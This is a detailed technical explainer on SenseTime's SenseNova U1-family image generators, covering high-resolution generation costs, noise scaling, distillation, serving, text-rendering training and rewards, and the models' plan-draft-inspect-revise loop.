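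Enlarging a small image takes less computation than generating a full-size one, because the compute-heavy model only has to produce the small image. A second program then adds pixels with made-up but plausible detail. This works well for leaves or fabric, where many different details would look right, but badly for blurred Chinese characters. The blur may hide which character was there, and the program can produce a sharp version of the wrong one.

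Another method is to divide the picture into tiles and generate or enlarge them one at a time, which limits the memory needed. Covering 7,680 × 4,320 pixels with tiles of 2,048 × 2,048 takes twelve tiles, four across and three down, with some overlap. Attention would then compare about a fifth as many pairs of U1's patches as it would for the whole picture. But because the network has no direct information about the other tiles while it works on one, colours can shift at the seams, and an object that should appear once can appear in several tiles. Blending the overlaps hides the seams but does not remove the extra objects.

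A file's dimensions don't show whether the model generated the image at full size or enlarged a smaller one. SenseTime claimed in July that the resolution was native, but TechNode's September report does not repeat the claim. Very small text offers a partial check. If characters that would be unreadable in a 2,048-pixel version are correct throughout an 8K file, the image probably wasn't simply enlarged, though an enlarger that also received the prompt could have produced them.

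### How large patches reduce the work

An 8K picture contains 240 × 135 = 32,400 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, it would contain four times as many (129,600), and attention over those tokens would require sixteen times as many comparisons.

This reduces the whole model's computation by less than a factor of sixteen, because much of a transformer's work is done on each token separately and grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. The published dimensions of U1 8B allow an estimate of the total. Each image token passes through about 8.2 billion weights, at roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. For each image token, attention adds about 690,000 operations for every token in the sequence. The last column of the table combines the two for one pass through the network, ignoring the prompt.

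| Image size | Patch side | Tokens | Attention comparisons | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 32 pixels | 4,096 | 17 million | 79 trillion |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 pixels | 16,384 | 268 million | 450 trillion |
| 7,680 × 4,320 | 32 pixels | 32,400 | 1.05 billion | 1,250 trillion |
| 7,680 × 4,320 | 16 pixels | 129,600 | 16.8 billion | 13,700 trillion |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 32 pixels | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 4,000 trillion |

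By this estimate, the larger patches reduce the computation for an 8K picture by a factor of about eleven. The picture still needs about sixteen times as much computation as a 2,048 × 2,048 picture, though it has eight times as many pixels. These figures are for a hypothetical 8K version of U1 8B. U1 Pro may be larger, and it may use a form of attention that needs less computation.

A model can use large patches without removing the VAE. With the Qwen team's VAE, a generator with one token per grid position would also process 32,400 tokens for an 8K picture. Any advantage of NEO-unify must therefore come from pixel quality or from the connection between understanding and generation.

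Sequence length is another obstacle. U1 handled sequences of up to 32,768 tokens in the later stages of training, according to *SenseNova-U1*. An 8K picture would leave room for only 368 more tokens, enough for a short prompt but far too few for a long design brief, a full-size reference picture or an earlier draft. A 4,096 × 4,096 picture uses only half of the sequence. If U1 Pro uses patches of 32 pixels, SenseTime must have trained it on longer sequences, reduced the size of reference pictures and drafts, or found some other way to save tokens.

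### SenseTime's explanation for U1 Pro

Lin Dahua, SenseTime's chief scientist, attributes U1 Pro's high resolution to large patches, adaptive control of the noise, overlapping patches, and changes to the sampling and the loss. The first two have clear counterparts in the open U1. The paper on U1 describes no overlapping patches, so U1 Pro apparently differs in at least that respect.

The list doesn't give enough detail to reproduce or check the method. U1 Pro's patch size, the amount of overlap and the noise formula are unknown. "Sampling" could refer to how the training software chooses noise levels or to the steps the finished model takes to generate a picture. It is unclear whether the new loss resembles the LPIPS loss that SenseTime added for U1.5. It is also unclear how many 8K pictures SenseTime used for training, and a model trained on few of them may fill much of an 8K image with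 texture that adds no real detail.

### Why a larger picture needs stronger noise

U1's noise scale grows with N, the number of image tokens:

σ = √(N / 64)

A 256 × 256 pixel image has 64 tokens, so σ is 1. At 2,048 × 2,048 there are 4,096 tokens and σ is 8, the highest value U1 used in training. Extrapolating the formula to 7,680 × 4,320, which has 32,400 tokens, gives σ = √(32,400 / 64) = 22.5, but U1 Pro may use another rule.

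The formula scales σ with the square root of N because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but leaves the picture mostly unchanged. If a picture's width and height both double, four pixels cover the area that one pixel covered before. In a smooth area such as a sky, the four have almost the same colour, so averaging them barely changes it. Their noise values are independent and partly cancel, so the average has half the spread of a single value. At the same σ, large shapes would therefore be easier to recognize in the bigger picture. To keep them equally hard to recognize, σ has to double, which matches the formula because N has grown by a factor of four.

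Without the adjustment, the layout of a large training picture would be visible through the noise at most values of t, the number that marks progress from noise to picture. The network would then get little training in producing a layout from noise alone, which it has to do when generating a picture.

*SenseNova-U1* gives a different reason for the square root, saying that it keeps the noise energy per token approximately constant, but the paper's own formula contradicts this. A token always covers 3,072 colour values, so the expected energy of its noise (the sum of the squared noise values) is 3,072 × σ². Because σ grows with the square root of the number of tokens, the energy per token grows in proportion to that number.

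| Image size | σ | Noise energy per token, relative to 256 × 256 | Noise after averaging down to the area of 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| 7,680 × 4,320 (extrapolated) | 22.5 | 506 | 1 |

The last column shows that the noise stays constant for a given part of the scene. If the goal were constant energy per token, σ would have to stay at 1 for every size. The explanation is mistaken, but that does not make the method wrong.

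The averaging argument applies to large shapes. The finest detail covers too few pixels to average over, so the stronger noise hides it for longer. If the pixel values have a spread of about 1, a single pixel of the training mixture contains more picture than noise only after t passes σ / (1 + σ). This threshold is 0.50 for the smallest pictures in the table, 0.89 for 2,048 × 2,048 and 0.96 for 8K.

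U1's training software rarely samples such late times. It draws t from a distribution centred near 0.3, in which values above 0.89 come up about once in 6,000 draws and values above 0.96 about once in two million. These numbers overstate the difficulty, because the network can recognize a line earlier by combining the pixels along it. Even so, a model trained this way at 8K would train very little on almost finished pictures. Sampling late times more often, or weighting them more heavily in the loss, would be a natural remedy and may be part of what Lin means by changes to the sampling and the loss.

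Before passing σ to the network, U1 divides it by a maximum value to scale it to between 0 and 1, encodes the result as a list of numbers and combines this with the encoding of t. If that maximum is 8, as the training range suggests, an 8K picture would produce an input of 2.8, far outside the range the network was trained on. So although the formula gives a noise level for any image size, the network still needs training at that size.

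### Grid lines between patches

Large patches can also leave visible borders. Attention passes information between patches throughout the network, but U1's last feedforward block and its MLP process each patch separately, so two neighbouring patches of sky can differ slightly in brightness. A single step in brightness may be invisible, but hundreds in straight rows form a grid. An 8K picture would contain 32,400 of these squares, each 2.7 mm wide when printed at 300 pixels per inch.

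SenseTime's researchers describe the grid when discussing reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and is rewarded for those with better automatic scores. They reduced the problem by freezing the last three transformer layers and the MLP of the generation stream, along with the whole understanding stream, so the weights that turn tokens into pixels kept their values from earlier training. They think the likely cause is that the model processes the patches independently, and they suggest replacing the MLP with PixelShuffle modules followed by two convolutional layers.

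ComfyUI Wiki describes a component of this kind in U1.5. The software first arranges the tokens in a grid matching their places in the picture. PixelShuffle then enlarges the grid by spreading the numbers at each position over several new positions. For example, one position with 400 numbers can become a two-by-two block with 100 numbers at each position. Several such stages bring the grid to the full size of the picture. Between stages, convolutional layers calculate each position from the three-by-three square around it. Near the edge of a patch, this square includes positions from the neighbouring patch, so the network can smooth the transition.

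ComfyUI Wiki reports that the new component substantially reduces the grid and makes later fine-tuning more reliable. The improvement is consistent with the researchers' diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because SenseTime also changed the training data and the loss for U1.5. Comparing U1.5 with a version that differs only in using the old MLP would settle the question.

Overlapping patches, which Lin names for U1 Pro, could solve the same problem in another way. Each token could produce a square of 40 × 40 pixels while the centres of the squares stayed 32 pixels apart. Neighbouring squares would then share a strip 8 pixels wide, where the model could blend the two versions, and the number of tokens would not change. The squares could also stay at 32 pixels but sit closer together, with centres 24 pixels apart. An 8K picture would then need 57,600 tokens and more than three times as many attention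 comparisons. The word "overlapping" fits both designs, so it is not enough to work out how much extra computation the smoother borders require. It could also refer only to how the model reads input patches.

It might also help to start training with smaller patches and enlarge them later, as Jiang and colleagues did. SenseTime could have trained U1 Pro this way without changing the compute needed to run the finished model, but nothing it has published indicates that it did.

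### What U1.5 shows about 4K

U1 was trained to generate images of up to 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, although it could read images of up to 4,096 × 4,096. U1.5 raised the output to what SenseTime calls native 4K. SenseNova, SenseTime's model brand, says in the model card that U1.5 has stronger patch layers, better data and an improved final stage of training. It promises a more coherent overall structure at 4K and more efficient generation, but gives no time or memory figures for that size.

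Most instructions for U1.5 still use 2,048 × 2,048. The model card's example command uses that size, which is also the default in DiffSynth-Studio's guide to *SenseNova-U1*. SGLang's instructions for U1.5 describe the family as trained around the 2K tier. Users can request 4K, but 2,048 × 2,048 seems safer for consistent quality.

The developers also list faults that remain in U1.5:

- Some prompts lead to excessive fine detail or oversaturated colours, and a lower guidance setting often helps.
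- Long, dense or small text can contain errors, as can text that mixes Chinese and English.
- Exact counts, alignment and the order of importance in a layout may be imperfect when a prompt sets many conditions.
- Small faces, hands and limbs can be unstable.
- Extensive edits can change parts of the picture that should have stayed the same.

The list is for an open model with 8 billion parameters for generation, and U1 Pro may do better on every point. But higher resolution alone does not fix these problems, and it can make some of them more frequent. Customers order large pictures to fit in more text, people and sections, and each addition can introduce another error. A small face that looked acceptable at 2,048 pixels may also look wrong in a print large enough to show its eyes.

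### Time and hardware

SenseTime reports U1 8B's speed for images of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. One step takes 0.415 seconds on the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and 0.443 seconds on the L40S, a data-centre card. The H100 and H200, which are more powerful data-centre chips, take about 0.15 seconds per step and 9 seconds for a full image, according to the model card for *SenseNova-U1*. In this setup, separate chips calculate the two predictions that guidance compares.

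At 50 steps, the H100 spends about 7.5 of the 9 seconds removing noise. If the time grew in proportion to the estimated operations, an 8K picture would take about two minutes on the same hardware. This is a rough figure for U1 and assumes the chips are equally efficient at both sizes. A designer who wants to choose among ten versions would therefore prefer to make the first drafts small.

#### Cutting 100 passes to 8

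With guidance, 50 steps require 100 passes through the network. SenseTime reduced the number of passes to 8 through distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate the results of a slower one. The new model takes 8 steps with one pass each, because it is trained to produce the guided result directly.

The method, distribution matching distillation, uses three copies of the original network. One copy becomes the fast generator. The second stays unchanged as a teacher and represents the pictures the original model produces. The third keeps learning from the generator's output, so it represents the pictures the generator currently produces. The training software adds noise to a generated picture, and the teacher and the third network each estimate how to remove it. Where their estimates differ, the generator's pictures differ systematically from the teacher's, and the software adjusts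 the generator to reduce the difference. It updates the third network five times for each generator update so that the third network keeps up with the generator's changes.

With this approach, the generator only has to produce pictures that are collectively similar to the teacher's, rather than copy any particular picture step by step. This is a more realistic goal for 8 steps than retracing a 50-step path. SenseTime trained only the generation stream this way, on a mixture of new pictures, edits, and sequences of text and images.

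Cutting the passes from 100 to 8 reduces the computation by a factor of 12.5, and DiffSynth-Studio's guide to *SenseNova-U1* gives a speed-up of roughly twelve times for the 8-step version of U1.5. A service that already runs the two guidance calculations in parallel would only cut each customer's wait to about a sixth, but it would free the chips used for the second calculation. By the same scaling as before, removing the noise from an 8K picture would take about 20 seconds instead of two minutes.

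Distillation can reduce image quality, especially in fine detail, because it leaves fewer steps for correcting errors. SenseTime's free website for U1 offers a distilled version, U1-Fast, only for infographics. SenseTime has not disclosed whether U1 Pro's 8K mode uses distillation, or how many steps it takes.

#### Memory and separate serving

The weights of U1.5 take up about 35 GB at the usual two bytes per number, more than most consumer graphics cards can hold. DiffSynth-Studio can run the model with as little as 4 GB of graphics memory by loading parts of it from disk when needed, which is much slower. For U1 on cards with 10 to 12 GB, SenseTime recommends using a compressed version and loading parts of it from main memory as needed. These methods reduce the memory needed for the weights but not the number of tokens, so they help less with very large pictures.

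Reference pictures add to the memory needed. In U1 8B, the stored keys and values take about 170 kilobytes per token, so a reference picture at full 8K size would need about 5.6 GB. SenseTime advises users of U1 to resize pictures to about 2,048 × 2,048 before editing them. If U1 Pro's service resized pictures this way, an 8K poster would lose its fine details and the model would have to generate new ones, even if the customer only wanted to correct one word.

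SenseTime runs the model on its servers as two separate programs. LightLLM reads the input and writes text, and LightX2V removes the noise from the picture. These tasks place different demands on the hardware. Text is generated one token at a time, and many users' requests can share a chip, while a picture needs the same heavy calculation over thousands of patches at every step. In a single program, a long image job could delay everyone waiting for text, and an 8K job would delay them longer.

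LightLLM passes the prompt's stored keys and values to LightX2V through shared memory. Operators can run the two programs on separate groups of chips, which SenseTime prefers for commercial use, or on the same group when they have less hardware. With separate groups, a provider can add chips for generation alone if it suddenly gets many orders for large posters.

These improvements affect both the price of an image and the time it takes to generate. In its results for the first half of 2026, SenseTime (2026) claimed that its computing platform had made image and video generation six times as efficient. The company did not name the model, image size or baseline, so readers cannot use the figure to calculate how long one 8K image from U1 Pro takes or what it costs.

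## How the model is trained to write legible text and follow a style

High resolution gives small lettering enough pixels, but the model still has to draw the right characters. SenseTime recommends U1 Pro for posters and infographics, where a spelling mistake can make the picture unusable. Unless the text names another version, the training stages and rewards below are those that *SenseNova-U1* describes for the open U1.

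### Why small text is difficult

Most parts of a picture can vary, such as the number of branches on a tree, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. Even if a model drew each character correctly 99.5% of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 37% of posters with 200 characters would be free of mistakes.

Ordinary training puts little weight on such mistakes because the flow-matching loss is an average over all pixels. In a 2,048 × 2,048 picture, a 24 × 24 pixel character covers about one seven-thousandth of the area.

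U1 splits a prompt's text into tokens the same way as the language model it was developed from, and such models often turn a common word like "open" into a single token. When that happens, the network has to learn from examples which letters the token stands for.

In *SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT-Infographic*, the developer community SuanNi lists blurred dense text, wrong list numbering, unreadable footnotes and misaligned sections as common faults in infographics. It also mentions bars and axis labels that don't match the data, which can happen even when the chart is legible.

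### From reading pictures to drawing them

SenseTime trained U1 to understand pictures before training it to generate them. The table shows the stages before reinforcement learning. "Interleaved" data are sequences that alternate between text and pictures, such as an illustrated tutorial.

| Stage | Weights trained | Steps | Tokens | Generated image size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding warm-up | Understanding | 120,000 | 0.75 trillion | None | Understanding only |
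| Generation pre-training, phase I | Generation | 120,000 | 0.25 trillion | 256² to 512² | Text-to-image only |
| Generation pre-training, phase II | Generation | 60,000 | 0.25 trillion | 512² to 2,048² | Text-to-image only |
| Generation pre-training, phase III | Generation | 120,000 | 0.88 trillion | 512² to 2,048² | 56% text-to-image, 7% interleaved; the rest mainly editing |
| Joint mid-training | Both | 84,000 | 1.19 trillion | 512² to 2,048² | 33% understanding, 37% text-to-image, 24% editing, 6% interleaved |
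| Fine-tuning | Both | 9,000 | 0.13 trillion | 512² to 2,048² | Same proportions, higher quality |

The warm-up started from NEO, an earlier model that reads pictures without a separate vision encoder. NEO computed queries and keys using separate weights for a token's place in the sequence and its position in the image. SenseTime merged them into one set, which halved the number of these weights but temporarily lowered accuracy. It therefore trained only the attention layers until accuracy recovered, and then trained the whole understanding stream.

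Infographics made up 14% of the pre-training data for understanding, and about 7% of the examples in the later mid-training data were exercises in reading text from images. It is unclear whether this training also helps the model write text, because SenseTime doesn't report a version trained without it.

During generation pre-training, SenseTime kept the understanding stream's weights fixed, which let the generation stream learn to produce images from a stable representation of the prompt. Training both streams at once could have disturbed the weights that process language, because the generator makes large errors early in training.

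Phase I used pictures of up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels but shrank anything larger than 512 × 512 to that size. Teaching objects and layouts this way takes little compute, but a character 24 pixels high in a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to 12. Fine lettering therefore depends more on the later phases, which kept pictures at up to 2,048 × 2,048. Phase III also introduced editing, reasoning and interleaved examples.

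Joint mid-training then updated both streams. It weighted the text loss at 0.1 and the image loss at 1, so it prioritized image quality. The researchers report that the model had nearly converged after 40,000 of the 84,000 steps, using fewer than 80 million examples.

For the short fine-tuning stage, SenseTime selected better examples of following instructions. It also rewrote vague requests in the understanding data to include explicit conditions on format, style and level of detail. Design briefs contain the same kinds of conditions, but SenseTime did not separately test whether the rewriting improved the pictures.

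### What the training pictures contain

About 40.5% of the text-to-image data shows nature, 26.7% people and 20.7% design. SenseTime added complex infographics and examples of Chinese and English lettering. The data also includes less common subjects such as posters, charts and cityscapes.

SenseTime first put the pictures through low-level filtering, which usually means discarding files that are too small, blurred or damaged, and then removed duplicates. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and writes text, captioned each remaining picture. A last filter checked quality.

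Captions matter especially for lettering. If a poster's caption is only "a red concert poster", the network can't connect the letters in the picture with words in the prompt, so it may learn that posters contain letter-like shapes without learning to spell. A caption that transcribes the poster provides the exact words.

SenseNova (2026) gives example prompts with this level of detail in the model card for an infographic version of U1. One describes a guide to a college entrance examination row by row, gives the wording of its labels, and notes that the text contains the misspelling "Oficial". It reads like a machine-written caption of an existing picture, which suggests how detailed the training captions for infographics may be.

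The editing data came mostly from the web. Natural scenes made up about 52% and people about 15%, and the rest were infographics and synthetic pictures. For each pair of pictures, SenseTime split the instruction into what should change and what should stay the same, then checked the result for both. This check is useful for text corrections, where a customer wants one word replaced and everything else unchanged.

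Infographics made up a larger share of the interleaved data, about 29%. But interleaved examples were only 6% of the joint training mix, so infographics from this data made up less than 2% of the mix.

### Learning from scores

After fine-tuning, SenseTime used reinforcement learning to improve spelling, style and overall appearance. Spelling needs a different method from ordinary training because a text-recognition program outputs characters, and a score based on them doesn't directly show how to change each pixel. Reinforcement learning only requires comparing the scores of the model's pictures.

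U1's method follows Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning technique for flow-matching models. The model generates 16 pictures for the same prompt, and the software scores them. It then calculates how far each picture is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a smaller group of four pictures has rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all the pictures score the same, the model learns nothing from the comparison. A prompt is therefore most useful when the model gets it right only some of the time.

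To train the model with these numbers, the software adds a little fresh noise at each generation step, which makes the step a random choice with a probability that the software can calculate. It then adjusts the weights so that the steps that led to better pictures become more likely and those that led to worse pictures become less likely. A small penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, which helps preserve what it learned earlier.

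SenseTime began with 600 training rounds devoted only to text, using prompts in English and Chinese. Each round used 48 prompts to produce 768 pictures, for a total of about 460,000. The model generated each picture in 10 steps instead of the usual 50, which greatly reduced the computation required.

#### Starting with the easier sizes

The rewards varied considerably between image sizes, so SenseTime introduced the difficult ones gradually. The pictures had the area of either a 1,536 × 1,536 or a 2,048 × 2,048 square, in five proportions from 9:16 to 16:9. Each combination had a difficulty d between 0 and 1. The software multiplied its normal chance of selection by this factor, limited to between 0 and 1:

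(progress − d) / 0.3 + 1

Progress rose from 0 to 1 over the first 200 rounds. A size with a difficulty of 0.5 first appeared after round 40 and reached its full share at round 100. The hardest possible size, with a difficulty of 1, would appear only after round 140. The software rescaled the chances so they always added up to 1.

The largest images in this stage were far smaller than 8K. If SenseTime trained U1 Pro the same way, the model would have to rely on what it learned at lower resolutions to render text at 8K.

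### What the text reward measures

For the text reward, PaddleOCR, an open-source text-recognition program, extracts the text from each picture. The training software counts the pieces of text it finds and compares them with the requested text:

text reward = pieces in common / pieces in either text

Repeated pieces count separately. The paper doesn't specify whether a piece is a character or a word, and the difference can be large, as these examples show (ignoring spaces):

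| Requested text | Text in the picture | Reward if characters count | Reward if words count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | OPFN | 3/5 | 0 |
| OPEN | NOPE | 1 | 0 |
| OPEN LATE | OPEN LATE LATE | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| OPEN LATE | LATE OPEN | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the two texts share O, P and N out of five different letters (O, P, E, F and N), so counting characters gives a reward of 3/5. This gives the model credit for a nearly correct word, which helps early in training. Counting words is stricter and would give "NOPE" no credit.

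Neither version accounts for word order, as the last row shows. This probably matters more for layout than for spelling, because image models rarely produce perfect anagrams. Two prices on a menu, two labels on a chart or two names under portraits could be swapped without changing the reward. Someone checking a finished infographic should therefore compare each number with its label, even when all the text is legible.

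The reward also depends on what PaddleOCR can recognize. PaddleOCR may misread decorative lettering that people find easy to read, and the model would then lose points for a good design. This could push the model towards plain, regular type. It may also recognize a character with a slightly wrong stroke as the correct one, in which case the reward would not penalize the error.

### Balancing text, style and appearance

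After the text-only rounds, SenseTime trained the 8B model for another 1,600 rounds, alternating between two groups of prompts. One group asked for specific text in a specific style. For these, a vision-language model rated the style from 1 to 4, and the software converted the rating to a value between 0 and 1:

reward = text reward + 0.5 × style reward

One extra point on the four-point style scale adds about 0.17, as much as raising the text score by 17 percentage points. A picture with correct text in completely the wrong style earns 1.0, while one with a text score of only 0.6 and a perfect style match earns 1.1, so a picture with spelling mistakes can score higher than one with correct text.

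The other group contained general prompts. For these, the reward was the HPSv3 human preference score, which depends on both the picture and the prompt.

SenseTime switched between the groups every round to balance their goals. Adding all the scores together would have been difficult because they use different scales. The text reward is always between 0 and 1, while HPSv3 scores have no fixed upper limit, so a gain in general appeal could easily have outweighed a spelling mistake. Alternating avoids adding the scores, but both rewards still change the same weights, so training on one goal can undo some progress on the other.

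#### Dark backgrounds and other side effects

The researchers found that the preference reward tended to favour darker backgrounds and did little to improve text accuracy. Such side effects are a known risk of reinforcement learning. If a scoring model rates dark pictures even slightly higher, thousands of comparisons can train the image model to produce them regularly. This is a particular problem for infographics, which often need a light background for reading and printing.

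SenseTime addressed the problem in the infographic version of U1, released in May 2026. According to SuanNi, the company changed the reward to penalize black backgrounds. It also extended mid-training with high-quality infographic data and adjusted the balance between understanding and generation during fine-tuning. In SenseNova's results, the share of infographics that were correct in every checked detail rose from 4.2% to 17%. Because SenseTime made several changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the new reward contributed.

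Reinforcement learning also made the grid between patches a concern, and SenseTime froze the last layers to limit it.

#### How much did reinforcement learning help?

The paper doesn't compare text accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. Outside researchers could do so, because SenseTime offers both versions for download, according to the *SenseNova-U1* model card.

U1's A3B model had 200 rounds of the mixed-reward training, and its 8B model had 1,600. The A3B model drew 88% of the words correctly on a test with several blocks of text per picture, compared with 94% for the 8B model. The researchers say the A3B model still had room to improve. Its shorter training may explain the difference, but the models also have different architectures.

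### Separate experts in U1.5 and U1.6

For U1.5, SenseTime trained specialized versions of the model, called experts, for text and infographics, for aesthetics and for editing, then combined their abilities in one model, as ComfyUI Wiki's *SenseNova-U1.5 Full Release* (2026) explains. Previously, a single model learned all the goals at once. These experts are different from the small networks of the same name inside U1 A3B, and the finished U1.5 has no router to choose between them.

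SenseTime combined the experts through on-policy distillation, in which the model in training produces its own attempts and an expert provides the target for improving them. The training then concentrates on mistakes that the combined model makes. If the model had only copied the experts' finished pictures, it might not have learned to recover from its own errors partway through a picture. The distillation that cuts U1's generation to 8 steps has a different purpose.

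Using separate experts prevents the text and appearance rewards from making conflicting changes to the same weights during reinforcement learning. The conflict could return when the experts are combined, since one set of weights must again serve every purpose. SenseTime has made available both the final U1.5 model and a version from before the expert training, so the overall effect can be examined. DiffSynth-Studio's guide to *SenseNova-U1* lists both.

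For U1.5, SenseTime also cleaned and expanded the editing examples and balanced the Chinese and English data better. ComfyUI Wiki reports that the preview could follow long, structured instructions even though its generation and editing data contained only simple prompts in JSON, a format for labelled data. This ability helps with layouts, where a prompt may specify the contents of every box. SenseNova lists errors in dense, small and mixed Chinese-English text among the final U1.5's remaining problems.

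In U1.6, SenseTime continued to use several experts and rewards. The Belarusian technology site kv.by reports that different types of images have their own training branches and criteria, and that posters are assessed specifically for text and layout. IT之家 describes an "infographic aesthetics model" for text and layout, and work on artistic lettering and text in perspective. SenseTime says these changes improve accuracy while keeping the lettering expressive.

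U1's text reward gives full marks for the right words even when they are in the wrong places. A layout assessment could correct this if it compares each piece of text with its intended position. A score for attractive spacing would still miss two swapped prices. Separately from these training rewards, U1.6 can check and correct its own text after drawing it.

### What may carry over to U1 Pro

U1 Pro may have benefited from much of this work. Its production version came out a month after the full release of U1.5, when SenseTime had already used separate experts. This makes it plausible that U1 Pro uses them too, but doesn't prove it. Lin Dahua cites changes to the sampling and the loss as reasons for U1 Pro's high resolution, but those changes may be unrelated to rewards for spelling or style.

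## How the model plans, checks and corrects an image

Training reduces spelling mistakes but does not eliminate them, so SenseTime also has the model inspect and redraw its drafts. SenseTime has only outlined U1 Pro's interleaved chain of thought, in which written reasoning alternates with draft images. This section therefore describes the mechanism used in the open U1, with details of checking from U1.6.

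### One infographic, from request to revision

Suppose a café asks for an infographic headed "COLD BREW AT HOME", with five numbered steps and the wording of each.

| Step | What the model adds to the sequence | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Nothing yet | The prompt supplies the heading and the five steps |
| Plan content and layout | Text | Heading across the top, five boxes in a column, light background |
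| Draft | An image | The heading comes out as "COLD BERW AT HOME", and the boxes are numbered 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 |
| Inspect the draft and state the faults | Text | "BERW" should be "BREW", and the fourth box should have the number 4 |
| Revise | A second image | Both faults corrected and, if all goes well, everything else unchanged |

U1.6 looks for both mistakes. With self-correction switched on, it checks its first image against the user's prompt for blurred text, wrong or garbled characters, English misspellings and muddled numbering, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】商湯(00020)發布及開源圖像生成模型SenseNova U1.6，引入自修正功能增文字準確性* (2026). It then proposes specific changes and generates a new version from the prompt and the first image. The correction happens within the same request, according to kv.by's *SenseTime открыла исходный код ИИ-модели SenseNova U1.6*.

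The written list of faults identifies which word and which number went wrong, so the model can use that information in its second attempt. Running the same prompt again without the list would produce a new random draft that could contain the same mistake or a different one.

### Why one network can do all the steps

U1 can plan, check and correct an image without extra components because text and images share one sequence. The understanding stream writes the plan, and the generation stream uses it to produce the draft. The finished draft contains no noise, so it can go back into the sequence as a clean image. Both the text that follows and the patches of the next image can then use it.

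This means the model can handle its own draft like a photograph that a user uploads. It inspects the draft the way it answers questions about a picture, and revises it the way it edits one. U1 learned both skills in training, and they limit how well the loop can work.

SenseTime argues that keeping visual and textual signals together in the context keeps the style consistent and lets a single model call complete the task. When two separate models share the work, they usually exchange a written description or a finished picture. In U1, the patches of the new image can use the internal representation of the old image at every layer, including details never described in text.

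U1's training included little of this kind of reasoning, however. Interleaved reasoning examples, which include a written chain of thought, made up only about 0.5% of its joint training mix. *SenseNova-U1* lists four categories of interleaved data (video, lifestyle, infographics and reasoning), none of which is devoted to faulty drafts and their corrections. According to a summary of the paper on BestHub, a site for developers, the interleaved mode was experimental and SenseTime had not yet tailored reinforcement learning to editing or interleaved tasks. U1.6 therefore probably needed additional training to correct images reliably, but SenseTime has not described any.

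### SenseTime's case for U1 Pro

The July press text that 曾 reprinted divides the history of image generation into three stages. In the first, models learned to make realistic pictures. In the second, users could request changes in ordinary language. In the third, where SenseTime places U1 Pro, the model delivers finished work. The company compares this to programming tools, which progressed from suggesting lines of code to completing whole tasks.

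SenseTime's main argument is that being able to interact is not the same as being able to deliver (能交互，不等于能交付). With an interactive editor, the customer still has to find each fault, describe it and check that the next version hasn't introduced another. This is a fair description of why interactive editing is slow, and SenseTime wants the model to take over that work. But the customer saves time only if the model's checks are reliable enough that nobody has to repeat them. SenseTime says U1 Pro rarely makes text errors but gives no error rate.

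The company also says that U1 Pro can go through dozens of rounds for one complex goal, and that its latest version at the time could control the overall style and individual pieces of text together. Doing both is difficult because changing the style also redraws the letters. If the café wanted its infographic in brush lettering, the model would have to repaint every word without misspelling any.

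U1's longest training sequences can hold only eight drafts of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, even without the prompt or the reasoning, so dozens of rounds at that size would not fit. U1 Pro may use longer sequences, discard old drafts or work on smaller ones. SenseTime may also count a written step as a round. If the loop runs on small drafts and the service produces the 8K image only at the end, that image needs its own inspection because it can contain new errors.

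#### A storyboard of 22 shots

SenseTime's example of a long task is a storyboard for a film called 沙影之刃, roughly "Blade of the Sand Shadow". U1 Pro first planned and generated a visual blueprint covering the story's world, the hero and the enemies, their costumes and weapons, and the colours of the desert. It then produced 22 consecutive shots in one go. SenseTime describes the shots as logically consistent.

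In long series, small changes often accumulate when each shot copies only the one before it, and the hero may be wearing a different coat by the last shot. If every shot refers to the same blueprint, an error in shot 5 need not spread to shot 6. The blueprint also saves tokens. At 2,048 × 2,048, a blueprint and one shot would need only about 8,200 tokens in U1, compared with about 90,000 for all 22 shots. It is unclear from the press text whether U1 Pro drew the shots separately or as panels of one large sheet.

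The storyboard shows that U1 Pro produced such a series at least once. It is not known how many attempts this took, how many faults the model corrected by itself, or whether a person chose among several versions.

### Evidence that planning helps

Written planning has the clearest evidence of any part of the loop. SenseTime tested both sizes of U1 with and without a chain of thought on two benchmarks, WISE and RISEBench, using the versions from before reinforcement learning. WISE tests whether pictures reflect knowledge of culture, time, space and science. RISEBench tests edits that require reasoning, such as showing what an object will look like later.

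| Model | WISE, without planning | WISE, with planning | RISEBench, without planning | RISEBench, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 8B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| U1 A3B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 25.3 | 30.0 |

Both scores in each pair come from the same model, so the improvement is due to the reasoning, not to different training data. It was largest when the model had to work out something the prompt didn't state. The A3B model's score rose from 7.1 to 20.0 on RISEBench's logical edits, but fell from 25.9 to 24.7 on edits about the passage of time. Neither test has the model inspect its image, so these results are evidence only for the benefit of planning.

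### Evidence from sequences of text and images

OpenING tests longer outputs that alternate between text and pictures. It scores them out of 10 for completeness, correctness, consistency across steps and several other qualities. With a chain of thought, U1 A3B averaged 9.16 and U1 8B averaged 9.07. Google's Nano Banana scored 8.85, and GPT-4o paired with the image generator DALL-E 3 scored 8.20.

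In the last pair, a language model uses a separate image tool, so the result seems to favour a single network, though DALL-E 3 dates from 2023 and its age may explain more of the gap than the division of labour does. OpenING also measures the quality of the whole output, which can be high even if the model never corrects a mistake.

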